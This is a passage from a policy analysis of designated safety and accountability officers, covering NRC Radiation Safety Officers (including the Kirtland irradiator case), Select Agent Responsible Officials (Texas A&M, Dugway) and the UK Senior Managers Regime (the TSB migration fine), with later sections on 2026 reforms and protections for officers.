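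The NRC's revised medical rules, which took effect in October 2002, required the hospital to give its Radiation Safety Officer the authority to stop unsafe operations. The officer could therefore have halted the implants when the dose calculations stopped. Instead, the programme ran until June 2008, when the hospital suspended it after discovering that a patient had received seeds weaker than the physician intended.

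It is less clear how much the officer knew. If the officer's staff checked only that each patient had a signed treatment order, they could have found the file in order even when the seeds were in the wrong place. The missing dose calculations were easier to spot, because noticing them required no knowledge of prostate surgery. The hospital could have required the calculations before allowing the next implant, which would have stopped the programme without anyone having to challenge a physician's skill.

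The 2003 case also bears on the NRC's current proposals. The NRC would let physicians revise a treatment order during most implant procedures if they document and sign the change within 24 hours. Hospitals could then use the revised order to decide whether a medical event had occurred. There is good reason to allow revisions, because a patient's condition can change during the procedure. But an officer would still need to compare the original and revised orders, since a physician who had missed the target could otherwise make the error harder to see by revising the order.

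A smaller but more recent example of an officer not receiving necessary information comes from the Palisades nuclear plant. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) reports that sensors detected elevated airborne radiation on two days during work there in February. Conditions met the criteria the plant had set in advance for stopping work, but the criteria did not help the radiation protection manager because on multiple occasions workers did not give the manager the required alerts. Staff also dismissed high readings from monitors on workers' lapels as cross-contamination, without properly checking. The NRC rated the violations as having very low safety significance and imposed no penalty, and the company said that no worker came near the federal dose limits.

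### Kirtland: the officer who kept the machine running

At Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, the officer was closely involved in the unsafe work. The base has an irradiator that exposes spacecraft electronics to a powerful cobalt-60 source. The source normally rises out of a lead shield for a test and then drops back. Operators control it from a separate building because the radiation beside it is dangerous. The Air Force supervises the site under a master licence, which lets it issue permits to its own bases. A Permit Radiation Safety Officer managed the site's daily work.

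On 5 March 2024, the source stuck in the raised position. The officer pulled an emergency cable meant to lower it, but the cable came apart at a connection he had altered on an unknown date between February 2012 and November 2023. Under the emergency procedure, operators were then supposed to contact the manufacturer for help. According to an NRC inspection report (2026), he had informal contact with the manufacturer, but the Air Force did not promptly obtain its assistance. On 18 March, he had staff bypass safety interlocks at the control panel and increase the power to the drive mechanism, and the source came down.

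When the Air Force began to investigate the cause, the officer told the investigator that the cable had offered no resistance when he pulled it, although he later admitted that it had. Partly because of his original account, the investigator blamed a loose cable. The officer also discouraged the investigator from mentioning a possible loose screw, writing that it would add "a potential layer of confusion for debate by an inspector".

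On 11 April, Air Force officials gave the officer verbal permission to make repairs as long as he followed the manufacturer's instructions. He had none, but he rebuilt the cable system, and a week later he ran the irradiator with the source still inside. The source stuck again, and this time bypassing the interlocks did not free it. It stayed unshielded until 10 October, when outside technicians, working behind shielding that a robot had placed, forced it down with a crowbar. They later found the real cause, a corroded metal ring whose broken pieces had jammed the mechanism.

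The NRC concluded that the officer knew he needed approved written procedures, or a written exception, before doing this work. He testified that he had asked for authorisation and coordinated the first attempt with the manufacturer, but other witnesses contradicted him. He admitted that he had ordered staff to disable the fire extinguishing system. It was disabled for most of the time the source was stuck, although its control panel showed a normal status, and he did not tell the base fire department.

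As the person running the site, he could have left the irradiator shut down after 18 March and waited for a qualified repair company. Stop authority was of little use because he was best placed to use it and wanted to get the machine working. His staff did not object to working without procedures. The officials above him had limited technical knowledge of the irradiator, and the Air Force's inspector was helping to manage the response while inspecting it. The requirement for written approval could have provided an independent check, but the officials let work begin on conditional verbal permission and did not confirm that he had met the condition.

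The findings are apparent violations, and the NRC said their number and description could still change. It offered the Air Force mediation or a conference before any final enforcement decision. In its *Request for U.S. Department of Labor Review of U.S. Air Force Failures* (2026), the New Mexico Environment Department asked federal labour officials to consider whether the case pointed to wider problems with worker safety.

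The NRC had used its powers against the Air Force before. The NRC (2018) issued a notice of violation after the Air Force's own inspection of the same Kirtland permit. In 2022 it proposed a $96,000 penalty for 14 apparent violations, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NRC fines Air Force for violations of radioactivity regulations* (2022). The NRC said seven involved thorium at Kirtland and four involved how the Air Force ran its master licence. These sanctions did not prevent the events of 2024, which is some evidence against relying on the upper part of the enforcement pyramid. However, most of the 2022 violations concerned other matters, and $96,000 is a small sum for the Air Force.

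After the accident, a licensed company rebuilt the irradiator with a stainless steel ring, and the Air Force gave operators more training on unusual conditions. In November 2025, operators heard a strange noise during a run. They stopped the irradiator and contacted management, who helped arrange for the company to examine it.

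## Acting for the institution before its regulator: the Responsible Official for dangerous pathogens

A US university that wants to study plague bacteria must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and APHIS run together. The registration lasts up to three years and covers particular pathogens, buildings, people and projects. To register, the university must name a Responsible Official to deal with the programme on its behalf. Unlike a Radiation Safety Officer, this official has no express power to stop work. The official's influence comes from the registration, because a scientist cannot add a pathogen or a postdoc to it without the official.

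The rule for human pathogens is 42 CFR 73.9. Its agricultural counterparts are 7 CFR 331.9 for plant pathogens and 9 CFR 121.9 for animal pathogens.

### One official for each registered entity

The government approves a Responsible Official only after a security risk assessment. The candidate sends the FBI a form, a photo ID and fingerprint cards, and the FBI checks its electronic records. This check does not test competence, and Section 73.9 requires only that the official be familiar with the select agent rules, with no required degree, examination or period of experience. A university lawyer with no training in microbiology could therefore qualify, whereas a Qualified Person or a Radiation Safety Officer must have relevant training. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* (2020) also advises that officials should understand the work well enough to make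 decisions about its safety and security.

The official must be physically present at the entity, and the rule specifically excludes supervision by telephone or video. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, an approved official or alternate must be on site during normal business hours and available for emergencies at other times. A campus with several laboratories can count as one location, so a university does not need an official in each building.

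The regulation makes alternates optional, though the programme recommends them. An alternate needs separate government approval and must have the official's full authority when standing in. Only one person can be the Responsible Official at a time, so the regulator does not have to work out who speaks for the entity.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2017) bars a Responsible Official from holding the same post, or serving as an alternate, at another entity. This rules out an equivalent of the contract Qualified Person who serves several clients. Someone who is only an alternate may hold that post at more than one entity. The programme advises against giving the official a second job in-house, especially at institutions with large or complex select agent work, but does not treat it as a violation.

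### Inspections, access and reports

The annual inspections must cover every registered room. The entity's own biosafety staff can carry them out, but a visit from federal inspectors does not count. The official also oversees annual drills and training, and reviews the entity's plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.

Anyone who needs access to select agents must pass the same FBI check as the official, and has no access until the programme approves them. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. About half of registered entities hold Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk if misused. Officials at these entities must also oversee continuing assessments of whether staff are suitable, since an FBI check can't show that a colleague has become unstable or angry.

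The official must also review each inactivation procedure annually. Inactivation destroys a pathogen's hazardous effects while keeping it useful for research. Staff can then handle the material under lighter precautions, so a failed procedure can endanger people who think the material is harmless. The official must investigate any failure, and must report it if it has no identifiable cause or is discovered after the material has moved elsewhere.

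These are the main reporting deadlines:

| Event | First report | Written form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft, loss or release, including a worker's exposure | Immediately | Form 3, within seven calendar days |
| Anthrax, plague, Ebola or another listed agent in a diagnostic specimen | Immediately | Form 4, within seven calendar days of identification |
| Any other select agent in a diagnostic specimen | None before the form | Form 4, within seven calendar days of identification |
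| A select agent in a sample sent to test a laboratory's proficiency | None before the form | Form 4, within 90 calendar days of receipt |
| An unexplained inactivation failure, or one discovered after the material has moved | Immediately | No standard form |

### From a cracked tube to a federal report

Suppose a postdoc is growing *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. On Monday morning a tube cracks in the centrifuge, and she opens the lid before noticing the crack. She leaves the room, follows the decontamination procedure and tells her supervisor, who calls the Responsible Official.

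The official must contact the federal programme immediately, without waiting for an internal inquiry into who was at fault. The university then has until the following Monday to submit Form 3. Meanwhile, the official should make sure the postdoc's doctor knows what was in the tube, because early tularaemia can look like flu.

If she later develops a fever, a hospital might send her blood to a state laboratory. If that laboratory is registered and identifies the bacterium, its own Responsible Official must report the finding immediately. The regulator could then learn of the infection from the state laboratory even if the university had reported nothing.

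The weak point comes earlier, when the postdoc has to notice the accident and admit it. If she wipes up the spill and tells no one, the official won't know there is anything to report. The rule also requires the official to make sure workers have the contact details of two federal hotlines that take anonymous reports. Workers can use these if they are nervous about telling the official, or if they have done so and got no response.

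An official whose colleagues are reluctant to report an accident can point out that reports are routine. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases from its 230 registered entities. None caused illness or death, or spread among workers or outside a laboratory. The programme received no reports of theft and nine of loss. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the entity recovered the missing material in the ninth. The programme suspended no registrations that year, so a prompt report evidently does not usually shut a laboratory down. The number of unreported accidents is unknown.

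### Influence without a veto

The Responsible Official does not sign off on routine experiments, but must apply to amend the entity's registration before the entity adds a pathogen, begins a new activity or replaces certain staff. The official also submits requests to receive select agents from other laboratories. The federal programme makes the final decision on these requests, but can approve only those the official has submitted. A scientist who has ignored safety training may therefore need the official's cooperation later.

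Under the manual, the official should also approve each inactivation procedure. This is close to release authority, since material can leave high containment as harmless only after staff have used such a procedure. But the official approves the method and doesn't certify each tube, so the approval also covers any tube in which the method fails.

The regulator can suspend a university's registration, which could stop every select agent project there, including those of scientists who had done nothing wrong. A Radiation Safety Officer, by contrast, can close one room and leave the rest of the hospital working. The Responsible Official can use the risk of suspension to win support from other researchers, who have a reason to make a careless colleague follow the rules. But that risk also makes it harder for the official to report a serious violation, because the official's own institution would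 suffer.

The regulator rarely goes that far. In 2024, the programme suspended nobody and revoked no registrations. Two entities were on corrective action plans, and the programme referred one to APHIS investigators. The annual figures don't show whether the threat of suspension works well enough to make suspension unnecessary or whether entities have little reason to fear it.

An official also needs authority inside the institution, and the federal manual describes what the entity must delegate. Employees must recognise the official's authority over compliance. The official must be able to influence operations, staffing and facilities, and must have access to senior management. The manual says the official should also be able to make or influence budget decisions, for example to get a ventilation system repaired. "Influence" is a fairly weak requirement, since a finance director could still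 refuse to pay for the repair.

An entity that does not give its Responsible Official enough authority "has failed in one of its primary responsibilities", according to the programme's FAQ. The FAQ sets no specific penalty for this, but an official can show it to a dean who thinks the job is clerical. The programme does not seem to assume that officials have this authority. In its 2023 training session, *Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Roles and Responsibilities*, it polled them on whether they had authority to act for their entity and whether staff supported them.

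### Texas A&M: an infection that nobody reported

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella* bacteria inside a chamber. She knew the equipment and had long experience with tuberculosis, but no training in *Brucella*. Her respirator and loose-fitting glasses were suitable for work with tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in. But *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that it entered through hers when she cleaned the chamber.

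In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened next. On 22 February, before anyone knew about the infection, CDC inspectors made a routine visit and recorded 47 departures from the rules. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor first thought she had flu. On 16 April, a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis, and she told the university.

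The university should have informed the CDC immediately, but it took about a year to do so. In November 2006, GAO staff asked the university officials who knew about the case whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, and the officials did not mention it. The university reported the infection only after a watchdog group discovered the lapse in documents obtained under freedom of information law.

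The CDC then investigated and found that the university had no permission to spray *Brucella*, that the infected researcher was not authorised to work with it, and that vials and animals were missing. On 20 April 2007, the CDC ordered the university to stop *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all experiments that turned select agents into aerosols. It later extended the order to every select agent project at the university, the first time it had stopped all such work at an entity.

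Before the diagnosis, the Responsible Official lacked the information to report an infection. The university knew of the infection once it was diagnosed, but GAO does not establish when the official learned of it. Lack of authority is a poor explanation for the failure to report, because telephoning the CDC required no budget and no scientist's consent. The university's silence in November suggests that at least some of its officials were unwilling to disclose the case. GAO noted that institutions may fear bad publicity, closer scrutiny from funders or the suspension of their research.

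Ignorance also played a part. The university's biosafety officer, who was an alternate Responsible Official, told GAO that he had no training in biosafety and did not know what an alternate was supposed to do, neither of which a security check would have revealed. He had taken on biosafety as an extra duty when his predecessor retired.

The investigation also found blood tests suggesting that several workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. The university reported the results on 24 April 2007, but then argued that some of the exposures might have happened before the workers joined. It told the CDC that it would count raised antibodies as an exposure only if the person developed symptoms. About half of infected people never develop symptoms, and CDC officials said that waiting for them could endanger workers. An official with authority to speak for an institution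 can also use it to argue for a narrow definition of what must be reported.

### Dugway: live anthrax in the post

In May 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that a laboratory at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax bacteria by mistake. Over 12 years, it had sent them to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). No one is known to have been infected.

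The shipments were supposed to contain inactivated bacteria, so the Responsible Official probably did not know that any were still alive. Someone who believes that a procedure kills anthrax has no failure to report, however much authority they have. A veto over each shipment might not have helped, because the person certifying it would have relied on the same procedure. GAO's evidence does not rule out that somebody at Dugway had doubts and kept quiet. But this case looks different from the one at Texas A&M, where people at the university knew about an infection and did not report it.

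An official could still have asked how anyone knew the procedure worked. Some experts told GAO that the federal programme had put too little emphasis on verifying inactivation procedures, which may have contributed to the releases of 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that validation was the laboratories' responsibility. The regulator also lacked good figures from which to detect the problem. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO could not establish how many inactivation failures had occurred between 2003 and 2015.

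Revised regulations in January 2017 added requirements for validating inactivation procedures. Under the current rule, the official must review a procedure every year, and also after a failure or a change of principal investigator. The rule gives the official a reason to ask for evidence before anything has gone wrong. These reviews require more scientific judgement than the rest of the official's duties in section 73.9, but the section still doesn't require a scientific qualification.

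Managers above the official need information too. In a separate 2016 review of federal laboratories, GAO warned that senior officials who do not routinely receive inspection results can mistake a systemic weakness for isolated lapses, as HSToday reported.

### Who inspects the laboratories

The CDC and APHIS, which run the programme, also own laboratories registered with it. To reduce this conflict of interest, they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture, which APHIS is part of. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year, including one at a laboratory APHIS itself owned. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

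GAO reports that the agencies have implemented all 11 recommendations it made in 2017. Under a joint procedure, each agency now leads inspections of the other's laboratories, and the agencies check this before and after each visit. They also commissioned an outside review, which produced eight further recommendations on independence in 2019.

Inspection capacity has been another concern. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC more than tripled, from 415 to 1,362, while the number of CDC inspectors rose only from 25 to 28 and the budget for the CDC's part of the programme fell. In 2009 GAO reported that some experts and federal officials thought oversight relied on self-policing, which in a registered laboratory depends heavily on the Responsible Official. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and now schedules them partly by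 risk, based on an entity's size, the agents it holds and its compliance record.

Frequent inspections can still miss the most dangerous work. Experts and laboratory staff complained to GAO that inspectors spent too long counting vials and checking records, down to whether a "Rob" in one document matched a "Robert" in another. A thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Senior APHIS officials said that inspectors could easily see whether a door had a lock, but found it harder to tell whether people were working safely. The Responsible Official is on site every working day, and so is better placed to judge how safely people work.

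## Assigning responsibility to named executives: the UK Senior Managers Regime

A US laboratory that holds select agents has one Responsible Official, whereas a UK bank has several senior managers who each answer to its regulators for their own area. They include the chief executive, the finance director and the head of technology.

### Why regulators struggled to hold bankers responsible

Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the LIBOR scandal, in which traders at several banks rigged a benchmark interest rate. In its 2013 report, the commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame by saying they had not known what their staff were doing or, if they had known, that a committee had made the decision and so no individual was at fault. The commission named the second excuse after *Murder on the Orient Express*,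 the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

HBOS, a large bank, needed a rescue in 2008. The regulator at the time fined only one of the bank's executives, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending, although other parts of the bank also lost money.

Regulators already vetted individuals under the older Approved Persons Regime, but it did little to tie particular responsibilities to them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the people who examined the crisis found that regime inadequate. Parliament broadly followed the commission's recommendations in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. *Strengthening accountability in banking*, a 2014 Bank of England consultation paper, said the new rules would make it easier for regulators and firms to hold individuals to account. The new regime began with banks in 2016, and the government later extended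 it to insurers and most other financial firms.

### How a firm assigns responsibility

The regulators first decide which jobs count as Senior Management Functions. By law, these are functions that might involve a risk of serious consequences for the firm or for wider UK interests. The regulators' numbered list includes the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the chair of the board, the head of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees. Number 18, "other overall responsibility", is for an executive who runs something important but fits none of the other functions on the list.

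A small firm may need very few of these functions. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that one person performs all of them in about 18,800 firms. It is already obvious who is responsible in those firms.

The firm then chooses someone for each function and applies to a regulator, which must agree that the person is fit and proper before they start. The regulator considers their honesty and competence, but the law does not require them to have a degree, whereas a Qualified Person must have one. In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264, according to the UK government. Firms complained of long delays in 2023, but the regulators now decide almost all applications within the legal limit of three months. The approval process lets a regulator block an appointment, but does not let it veto what the person does once in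 the role.

Each application includes a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what the person will answer for. The regulators also list responsibilities that firms must assign to a named senior manager, such as preventing financial crime and protecting clients' assets. When responsibilities change significantly, the firm must update the statement and send it to the regulator. A firm must also arrange a proper handover when one senior manager replaces another, so that the new manager cannot easily claim to have been unaware of known problems.

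A Management Responsibilities Map combines the statements and shows how the firm's management is organised. It should reveal gaps that no single statement would show, such as when the heads of technology and purchasing each think the other is checking a software supplier.

The Conduct Rules set basic standards for almost everyone in the firm, with extra rules for senior managers. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires each senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. The Certification Regime covers people below senior manager level whose jobs could significantly harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulator, must certify each year that they are fit and proper. In June 2025 about 139,000 people held certificates.

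### The Duty of Responsibility and who must prove it

Under the Duty of Responsibility, a regulator can punish a senior manager for a breach by the firm, but not merely because the breach was serious or the manager was senior. The table shows what has to be established and how Parliament changed the burden of proof.

| Element | 2013 Act, as first passed | Law since 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm broke a regulatory requirement | Regulator must prove it | Regulator must prove it |
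| At the time, the manager was responsible for the activities in which the breach occurred | Regulator must prove it | Regulator must prove it |
| Steps that someone in the manager's position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach | Manager must show that they took them | Regulator must prove that the manager did not take them |

A senior manager's reckless decision falls outside the Duty if the firm breaks no rule. The Duty also does not cover a manager who was not responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, so the Statement of Responsibilities matters as evidence. A manager who asked the right questions but got false answers may have a good defence, because the test concerns the steps they took, not whether those steps worked.

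The original version, with its reversed burden of proof, came from the banking commission. A reasonable argument for it is that senior managers know what they read, whom they asked and why they were satisfied, whereas a regulator investigating two years later may find only committee minutes. Managers who have to provide the explanation gain little by saying that everyone decided together.

But under the reversed burden of proof, a manager who had acted properly could also lose a case because a conversation left no record. Careful people might turn down the job, or spend much of their time gathering evidence for their own defence. Parliament removed the reversed burden in the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, before the regulators had used it, as the government prepared to extend the regime to thousands of smaller firms. The change made cases harder for regulators to win, but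 senior managers still have a reason to keep good records, because a regulator will ask for their side whoever has the burden of proof.

### Carlos Abarca and TSB's failed migration

On the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, the retail bank TSB moved to a new computer platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking then failed for many customers, and payments and branch technology also had problems, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ex CIO fined for bank IT migration failures* (2023).

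Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's information technology generally. He held function 18, which covers executives who fit no other description, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The main supplier was SABIS, which belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, Banco de Sabadell. Abarca had previously been chief information officer at Sabadell and chief executive of SABIS, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

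The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, listed his main failings in a news release. He did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity to do the work, or that TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. He also told TSB's board that the supplier was ready without giving enough thought to whether he should investigate further. These failings concern checks that he did not make rather than his former jobs, though his years at SABIS might have made him too ready to trust it.

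Abarca's assurance to the board was a little like a Qualified Person's certificate, in that one named person vouched for something thousands of others would depend on. But the Senior Managers Regime did not require the board to have his assurance before going ahead. If he had refused, the board could legally have taken someone else's advice or accepted the risk.

In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million because the bank settled. With the FCA's penalty, TSB's fines came to about £48.5 million, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. The PRA fined Abarca £116,600 in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. He paid £81,620 after a 30 percent discount because he also settled.

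The PRA fined Abarca for breaching Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 over the two years from March 2016 to the weekend of the migration. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) cites section 66 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the general power to discipline individuals. That power covers breaches of both the Conduct Rules and the Duty of Responsibility, so the section number alone does not identify the ground for the fine. Because the PRA named a Conduct Rule, the case is consistent with the 2026 statement by HSF Kramer's lawyers that there had been no cases under the Duty of Responsibility.

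The PRA could probably have used the Duty as well. It had already found that TSB broke its rules, and it found that Abarca, who was responsible for the migration, had not taken reasonable steps. The conduct rule also requires reasonable steps, but the regulator does not have to show that the firm broke a rule. A regulator with a strong case may find the conduct rule easier to use, so the lack of cases under the Duty is weak evidence that senior managers are safe from punishment.

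The case does not settle whether a senior manager can be liable for misconduct by people further down the organisation. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA made direct findings about Abarca's own conduct, so it did not have to decide that question.

It may also become harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. Abarca could have asked SABIS for more evidence or sent somebody to check. A manager responsible for an AI system that acts largely on its own may not know what evidence would be enough. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, identified this problem. Its respondents did not want to replace the accountability model, but in some cases it might be clear who was responsible for a system and still be hard to demonstrate that they controlled it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View*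 (2026), the review pointed to a need for more guidance on reasonable steps.

### Few fines against individuals

Abarca's fine was the first for breaking a Conduct Rule that applies only to senior managers. The regulators had fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, in 2018, but under a rule that also applies to ordinary staff.

The FCA disclosed that on 27 April 2022 it had 47 open investigations into people holding senior management functions. Macfarlanes expected these to lead to more fines within one or two years. But in 2026 HSF Kramer wrote that the regime had not noticeably increased enforcement against individuals, at least in the public's perception. An investigation can end without any finding, and the 2022 figure does not show how many of these did.

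The regime depends on senior managers believing that they might have to explain themselves. When the government asked for views on the regime in 2023, several respondents worried that the small number of cases had led some senior managers to think a breach would not bring enforcement action. A few wanted the regulators to bring more cases. A fine of £81,620 is also small compared with what TSB paid, though damage to a person's career may deter more than the money.

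### What firms say and how they behave

Most of the evidence for the regime is the opinion of people in finance. The government's 2023 call for evidence received 83 responses, from banks, insurers, investment firms, trade bodies, lawyers, academics and members of the public. Over two thirds said the regime had achieved its aims of reducing harm to consumers, strengthening market integrity and making firms safer. They said handovers, Statements of Responsibilities and responsibility maps had encouraged managers to take more responsibility. Several also thought the regime had helped the Treasury manage the instability that followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

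These respondents were not a random sample, and many were judging themselves. A bank has little reason to tell the government that its executives remain unaccountable. But firms also had an obvious interest in attacking a costly regime, and a third of respondents did call parts of it burdensome, so it counts in the regime's favour that most still supported its aims. Their support is better evidence that firms find the rules tolerable than that customers are safer.

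The PRA's own evaluation in 2020 has much the same weakness, because it relied largely on surveys and interviews. Most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. *PS12/26* (2026), the PRA's policy statement on its latest changes, describes the regime as "widely regarded as having improved the safety and soundness" of firms, which is a claim about its reputation. Measuring the regime's effect on conduct would require comparing something like rule breaches, customer losses or computer failures with what would have happened without it.

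Researchers could attempt that comparison in one way by using the regime's gradual extension. Banks came under it before insurers, and insurers before most other firms, so for a few years people doing similar jobs worked under different rules. Researchers could check whether failures fell faster in the firms it covered first. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because regulators were also changing other rules after the crisis, and the number of recorded breaches depends on how closely regulators look for them.

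Some indirect evidence suggests that people take personal accountability seriously. In the government's 2025 consultation, several firms said it deterred international candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior jobs in the UK. These firms, too, wanted lighter rules. If they are right, accountability affects people's choices even when fines are rare, and it may drive away some good managers as well as careless ones.

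### The 2026 reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the regime. On 24 April 2026 the regulators made the changes that did not need new legislation. For example, if a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously it had to obtain the approval within that time. Firms also have up to six months to report changes to Statements of Responsibilities and maps, and no longer need new criminal record checks when somebody moves within a group. A smaller set of changes followed in July, including higher size thresholds for the strictest version of the regime.

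On 22 October the regulators proposed a second and larger set, on which they are consulting until 22 January 2027:

| Part of the regime | Rules now | Proposed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing senior managers | A regulator must approve each one first | For some roles, the firm checks the person and notifies the regulator |
| Statements and maps | The firm sends updates to the regulator | The firm keeps them up to date and provides them on request |
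| Staff below senior managers | Annual certificates for those who could cause significant harm | No certificates; other rules on competence and integrity remain |
| Training on the Conduct Rules | The firm takes all reasonable steps to ensure that staff understand them | Under the FCA's rules, the firm tells staff which rules apply and what happens if they break them |
| Temporary cover for a senior manager | 12 weeks to submit an application | 18 weeks |
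| Duty of Responsibility | Applies to all senior managers | No change, including for those whom the firm only notifies |

The chief executive, chief finance officer, chief risk officer and chair of the board would still need approval. The chief operations officer would too, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents, though the regulators plan to reconsider this after two years. The roles that would move to notification include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees. The PRA expects about 43 percent fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

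The FCA would also abolish function 18, which Abarca held, and pass its responsibilities to other senior managers. A technology chief like him might instead come under the chief operations function, which covers similar work. If not, responsibility for a large computer project could move to an executive further from the detail. The FCA plans to let those executives rely more on delegation and layers of management to demonstrate accountability, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026). That may be realistic in a large bank, but it could also make it harder to show that the executive at the top should have known about a particular problem.

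Many of these proposals depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Bill would repeal the Certification Regime, let the regulators accept notification for some roles, and remove the detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities from statute. It would cut the time limit for deciding applications from three months to two. By late July the Lords had spent six days on the Bill in committee, and its next stage was due after the summer recess, according to Mondaq's *The New Financial Services And Markets Bill*.

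The Bill was still awaiting Royal Assent, the final step before it becomes law, when Legal 500 published its article on 23 November. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them into effect about six months later. Until then, firms must follow the existing rules.

The regime is also expanding. The FCA has decided to apply it to authorised cryptoasset firms, and the Bill would extend it to appointed representatives, which are businesses that sell financial services under another firm's authorisation. But the government has put off applying it to stock exchanges and clearing houses.

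### Less paperwork or weaker accountability

The case for the reforms is that much of the cost has little to do with holding executives responsible, so firms could drop the certification paperwork while senior managers remained liable for the same failures. The FCA estimates firms' annual compliance costs at £434.5 million and expects them to fall by about 53 percent, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Ending certification accounts for £133 million of the saving, which is more than half. Some firms must carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several told the government that the certificate had become a formality.

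The Statements of Responsibilities have also produced some pointless work. Respondents to the 2025 consultation complained about having to revise them when responsibilities were delegated temporarily or reporting lines changed slightly. The FCA reasonably proposes to drop the statement for firms where one person performs every senior function.

Critics have a better argument about appointments. The head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee are there partly to challenge the executives. Under the proposals, a senior manager inside the firm would be responsible for checking their suitability, and the firm would normally tell the regulator only after choosing them. Some respondents to the government's consultation feared that the checks would lose the regulator's objectivity, and that regulators would learn less from seeing who was leaving and arriving. Regulators could still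 require firms to seek approval in exceptional cases, such as when they had serious concerns about how a firm was run, but they would already have to know about the problems.

Ending routine submission of the documents may matter more than it seems. Regulators wanted a written record because, after the crisis, they could not tell who had been responsible. Firms would still have to keep that record up to date, but a regulator might not see it until something had gone wrong, when executives would have a reason to argue over what it meant. A copy submitted earlier would at least show what everyone had agreed before the failure.

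This risk is manageable if regulators often ask for the documents without warning. The FCA accepts that its proposals could introduce risk and has asked whether it should keep parts of the existing system, such as certificates for a smaller group of staff, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). With the detail in their own rulebooks, regulators could restore or remove requirements without waiting for Parliament.

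## Protection from the employer and personal penalties

A designated officer may have to block the work of the organisation that pays them. An employer that resents a refusal can dismiss the officer or, less visibly, cut the officer's budget, withhold a promotion or add a second job that leaves little time for the first. Some laws make such retaliation harder, while others penalise officers who give in to pressure.

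### Notice, retaliation, access, pay and second jobs

The weakest protection is a rule that a company must tell the regulator when it replaces its safety officer. EU law requires this of medicines manufacturers but does not require them to give a reason, so a company can present a forced departure as routine.

When a listed company changes its auditor, US securities rules require the company to disclose any significant disagreements with the old auditor over roughly the previous two years. The old auditor must then state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. A departing safety officer could have the same right of reply at very little cost.

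Bans on retaliation help an officer who is still in post. Under the US Energy Reorganization Act, a nuclear worker whose employer punishes them for raising a safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win reinstatement and back pay. The NRC's *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* (1973), still in force, allows any worker to speak privately to an inspector about a suspected violation during an inspection, or to request an inspection in writing. The NRC gives the employer a copy of the request, but normally leaves out the worker's name if the worker asks.

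Leaving out the officer's name may not help much in a hospital with one Radiation Safety Officer, because a detailed complaint would be easy to trace. A worker's right to request an inspection covers only the radiological conditions in which they work, so an officer worried about radiation doses to patients, as at the Philadelphia hospital, might have to raise the matter with an inspector directly.

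Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, executives cannot remove a bank's head of risk management unless the board, in its supervisory role, agrees beforehand. This protects the head of risk only if the directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive. The head of risk can also take concerns straight to the board. Banks must pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of the profits of the business they check. The NRC's medical rule on the Radiation Safety Officer has no such pay requirement, so a hospital could tie the officer's bonus to the number of treatments.

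Banning second jobs is awkward because a small organisation may not have enough work for a full-time officer. The Federal Select Agent Program only advises against them, and tells entities to consider their size, staff numbers and the official's resources.

| Officer | When the officer is replaced | Protection from punishment | Other jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
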